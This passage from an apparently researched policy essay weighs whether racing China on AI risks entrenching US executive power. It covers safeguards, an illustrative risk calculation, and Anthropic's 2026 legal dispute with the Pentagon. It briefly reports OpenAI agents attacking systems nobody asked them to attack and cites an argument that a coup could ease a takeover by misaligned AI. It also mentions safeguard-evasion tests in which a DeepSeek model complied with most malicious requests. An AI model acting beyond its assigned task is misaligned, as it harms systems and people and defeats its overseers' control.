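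Elections and federalism should last longer, because the president doesn't employ the people who count the votes. States can keep humans in charge of polling stations whatever federal agencies do. But two years between elections is a long time if AI advances as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a ruling party uses superhuman campaigning to win landslides, so elections continue but no longer restrain it. Governors would have little defence against automated federal forces, and Trump has already sent the National Guard to Los Angeles without the governor's consent.

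Competition between AI companies may be the safeguard that automation weakens least. If several companies have models of similar strength, they can examine each other's systems, and a president cannot get everything he needs from one obedient supplier. This also suggests a safer way to race, because the United States can be far ahead of China without any single American project being far ahead of the others. Merging those projects into one national project would remove this safeguard.

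AI could also strengthen the institutions that check the president. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes AI as a technology that increases the power of whoever uses it, including judges and legislators. Fisher agrees that AI could strengthen these institutions, but expects the executive branch to gain most by default because it does far more of the government's work than Congress does.

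The comparative reply is therefore very strong today, while both countries' leaders still depend on people. Automation would free Xi from that dependence too, so it wouldn't make China safer. But it would remove a protection that Americans now have, and the gap between the two countries would then depend much more on the rules Americans had already built into their machines.

### An illustration with invented numbers

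As in the earlier illustration, assume that either the United States or China will lead. Let qC be the chance that a Chinese lead ends in entrenchment, qU the chance that an American lead does, and a the amount by which racing raises the chance of an American lead. Racing then lowers the overall risk of entrenchment by

a(qC − qU)

If a is 0.3, qC is 0.9 and qU is 0.1, the benefit is 24 percentage points. If American decline raises qU to 0.4, the benefit falls to 15 percentage points.

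The calculation so far assumes that racing leaves American safeguards unchanged. Suppose instead that the haste, secrecy and centralisation of racing raise qU by d = 0.1, and that the United States would have a chance of s = 0.6 of leading without racing. The damage applies whenever the United States leads, including when it would have led anyway, so the total damage is (s + a)d, or 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

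| qU before any damage from racing | Benefit if racing does no damage | Benefit after subtracting 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 |

Decline alone makes racing harmful only when qU exceeds qC, but damage from racing can make it harmful at a much lower qU. With qU at 0.4, racing does more harm than good once d exceeds about 0.17. A country that is already well ahead can tolerate even less of this damage. If the United States had a 0.8 chance of leading without racing, and racing added only 0.1, the benefit of 0.05 would be smaller than the harm of 0.09.

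If losing control of AI is as bad as entrenchment, then in the middle row of the table, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of losing control by less than 6 percentage points. The risks of entrenchment and losing control may rise together. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a coup attempt would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, because the plotter has to trust the machines and cannot easily use other people to control them.

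The same arithmetic gives some support to Fisher and to Harris and Harris. Suppose stronger oversight cuts the damage to safeguards from 0.1 to 0.02 but slows the American effort, so that racing adds 0.25 to the chance of leading instead of 0.3. With qU at 0.4, the benefit is then about 0.11, nearly twice the 0.06 from the faster race.

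## The argument put to the test in 2026

Amodei, who set out the entente strategy, accepted part of the objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He ranked the actors he most feared would use powerful AI to seize or keep power. The CCP came first and democracies with competitive AI came second, ahead of less democratic countries with large data centres and AI companies like his own.

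Amodei's reason is close to Forethought's. He argues that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards that normally stop armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the public. He said some of these safeguards were "already gradually eroding in some democracies", without naming any. This danger was absent from his 2024 discussion of governance, so the ranking was a real change.

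### Arming democracies within limits

Amodei still wants democracies to win. He argues that only comparably powerful AI could stop an autocracy's drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, and that nobody may be able to catch up with the leader once each generation of AI designs the next. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but which sometimes attacks the body itself.

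His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He thinks the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would probably let the government record every conversation held in public. Officials could never have listened to all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would therefore support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

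Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. Amodei mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

An amendment might not pass in time. It needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away. He wants democracies to have the tools now, before the laws that would limit their use. In the meantime the limits had to come from somewhere else, and Anthropic was trying to impose two by contract.

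### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms of use barred customers from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude for an internal platform and asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026).

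Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

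Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every point. She called the government's record "slim" and found that it had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for speech and that the government had not given Anthropic proper notice. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that her ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude by lawful means.

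On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation, by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once refused government users' requests. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

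Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and did not apply to a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases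 since 2018. For now, the designation before the appeals court stands and keeps Claude out of work done for the department.

### Punishment or civilian control?

Supporters of the government see an elected administration that refused to let a contractor set military policy. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The department was worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had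 no remote "kill switch".

Democratic principles lend weight to this reading, because nobody elected Amodei. A company's chief executive having a veto over the army is also one of the dangers that Aschenbrenner described.

Anthropic's supporters see a government punishing a company for saying no. If the Pentagon had only wanted a more willing supplier, it could have ended the contract and hired one. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA called the appeals ruling troubling and said it would leave contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

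Each reading fits some of the measures better than others. Refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms was an ordinary government decision. Forbidding every defence contractor to deal with the company at all was much harder to explain as a precaution, and the government produced little evidence to justify it.

Both sides said they would stay within the law, but they disagreed about who should set limits where the law sets none. Amodei had argued a month earlier that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The phrase "all lawful uses" would cover any surveillance that the law did not yet forbid. A contract is a poor substitute for a law limiting such surveillance, because the government can change suppliers, but it was the protection available in February.

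### The courts and the comparative reply

The case is some of the best evidence for the comparative reply. A company refused a demand from the military, sued the president's administration and won a court order within a month. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company in the appeals court. The CCP does not allow Chinese AI companies to do anything comparable.

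But the courts did far more to protect Anthropic's right to object to certain uses of AI than to protect the public from those uses. Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The appeals judges also accepted that the department could exclude the company first and hear its side later because it needed to act quickly. In the fast-moving emergency that Aschenbrenner expects, a government could make that argument for almost any action.

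Competition between AI companies also restrained the government less than the comparative reply assumes, because the Pentagon could turn to other companies when Anthropic refused. It can do so only if those companies refuse too, or if the law sets the same limits for every company.

The appeals ruling may also affect the plan to train military AI to refuse illegal orders. If a developer's motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon might treat it as a supply chain risk when a model trained this way refuses an order the Pentagon considers legal. Congress could prevent this by requiring models to refuse illegal orders.

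### Denying China a lead and trusting the United States with one

On 14 May, five days before the appeals court heard the case, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), its fullest statement of the race argument. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, it leaves loopholes in those controls open, and Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones.

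The paper does not discuss how the US government might abuse its lead. It warns that AI may free rulers from depending on human enforcers, but applies the point only to authoritarian regimes. It argues that responsibility for AI should rest with "democratically elected governments". It refers readers to *The Adolescence of Technology* for AI's effects on society, but does not repeat that essay's warning about democracies. It also credits senior officials at the Department of War with drawing attention to Chinese copying of American models, although the department had blacklisted the company ten weeks earlier.

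A policy paper about China doesn't have to cover everything, but some of its proposals depend much less than others on trusting the United States.

| What Anthropic proposes or hopes for | What it requires of the United States |
|---|---|
| Stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres | That it would use a lead less badly than the CCP |
| Tighten controls on chip-making tools | The same |
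| Stop Chinese labs from copying American models | The same |
| Speed up adoption of AI in government | That courts and Congress can restrain the officials who use it |
| Make American AI the backbone of the world economy | That it will not exploit other countries' dependence |
| Let democracies set the world's rules for AI | That it will obey those rules itself |

The proposals in the first three rows would deny China a lead. Anthropic's case for them rests largely on computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that, with stronger controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chinese labs stay close partly through "distillation", in which they use thousands of fake accounts to collect an American model's answers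 and train their own models on them. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote use of American chips, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

These measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them. But the case for them doesn't depend on its motives. Export controls raise the chance of an American lead without requiring the haste, secrecy and centralisation that caused the harm in the earlier worked example. Someone who thinks an American lead would be dangerous, but less dangerous than a Chinese one, could support them without trusting the White House.

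Apart from its argument about constitutions, the paper cites safety practices as a reason to prefer American developers. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But this is evidence about carelessness, and it is little help in predicting what a careful government might do to its opponents.

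The other three proposals would give the United States more power, and a government with few restraints could misuse all of them. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on American AI would have little defence if Washington threatened to cut it off. Denial and dominance overlap in practice, because holding China back widens the American lead whether or not anyone trusts the United States with it. The distinction is therefore most useful for deciding what to do alongside denial. A government that restricts chip sales could also slow down AI development at home, or it could use the extra time to build an automated army.

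### The June essay and the rules for joining

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), supplied much of what his company's paper had left out. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans. Those used abroad would have to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps through an "off switch" held by judges or a legal review panel. He would stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies, which current law allows. He would also give anyone facing government legal or regulatory action the right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

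These rules are more concrete than January's and fit the dangers better. The last rule would be expensive, but it addresses Fisher's worry that the executive will by default gain the most from AI.

Amodei would also require members of his coalition of democracies to reject AI-powered repression and have safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States. The United States did not yet meet that standard, since he was still asking it to close the data loophole. He does not explain who would tell the United States that it fell short. Each member keeps full authority over its own affairs, and a coalition built on sharing chips and chip-making equipment could hardly expel the country whose companies develop the most capable chips.

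Another proposal in the essay would give the government more power over AI companies. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block models that fail tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and his own company's experience that spring shows why it is needed.

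### Slowing down without falling behind

By September, Amodei's main worry had shifted from who controls AI to whether anyone does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

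This brings Amodei closer to Tegmark, who had argued in 2024 that racing would leave nobody in control. But Amodei still makes the race argument. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and it still supported export controls. It proposed legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. All five concern how companies develop AI. They don't include the June proposals on drones, surveillance and citizens' rights, so Congress could adopt all five without limiting a president's use of AI.

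To a China hawk, slowing down looks like helping Beijing, and Anthropic's own estimates show why. In May the company estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If the United States delayed by a year or two and China did not slow down, China would overtake it.

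Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not give up the American lead, and two of his arguments support this. Tighter chip controls would slow China too, and if Chinese labs depend on copying American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy. Neither effect is certain to offset a delay of a year or more, so a long slowdown probably needs an agreement with China, which Amodei admits would be hard to verify. In a footnote in November, he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

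Amodei's proposals have had a mixed reception at best in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine *National Review*, reported a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed him all year over China and open-source AI, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). In January, Amodei had mocked the case for selling chips to China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

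### Critics who doubt that anyone should lead

Other critics think Amodei still concedes too little. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter attack. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that a slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, because factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became strong enough to outweigh these, he questions whether the United States would still control it.

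Bauschard's position amounts to preventing Chinese dominance without seeking American dominance. Amodei's reply, in his January essay, was that even if rival powers balanced each other, each could use AI to repress its own people permanently. That is a serious drawback of a balance of power, but the same danger exists inside the United States, and a larger lead over China would do nothing to prevent it there.

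Writers outside the two countries are more concerned about being left out. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in the German news site The Decoder, describes the June plan as like-minded democracies walling themselves off. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, argues that an early concern about misuse of AI in general became a concern about China in particular. Anthropic's May paper fits that description better than Amodei's essays do.

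The Tokyo-based Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments had joined the coalition, so a closed group of states cannot manage the risk. Amodei answers that the coalition should grow until, ideally, it includes everyone. Until then, its members would write the rules for a technology that also affects outsiders, who would have no way to hold the strongest member to those rules.
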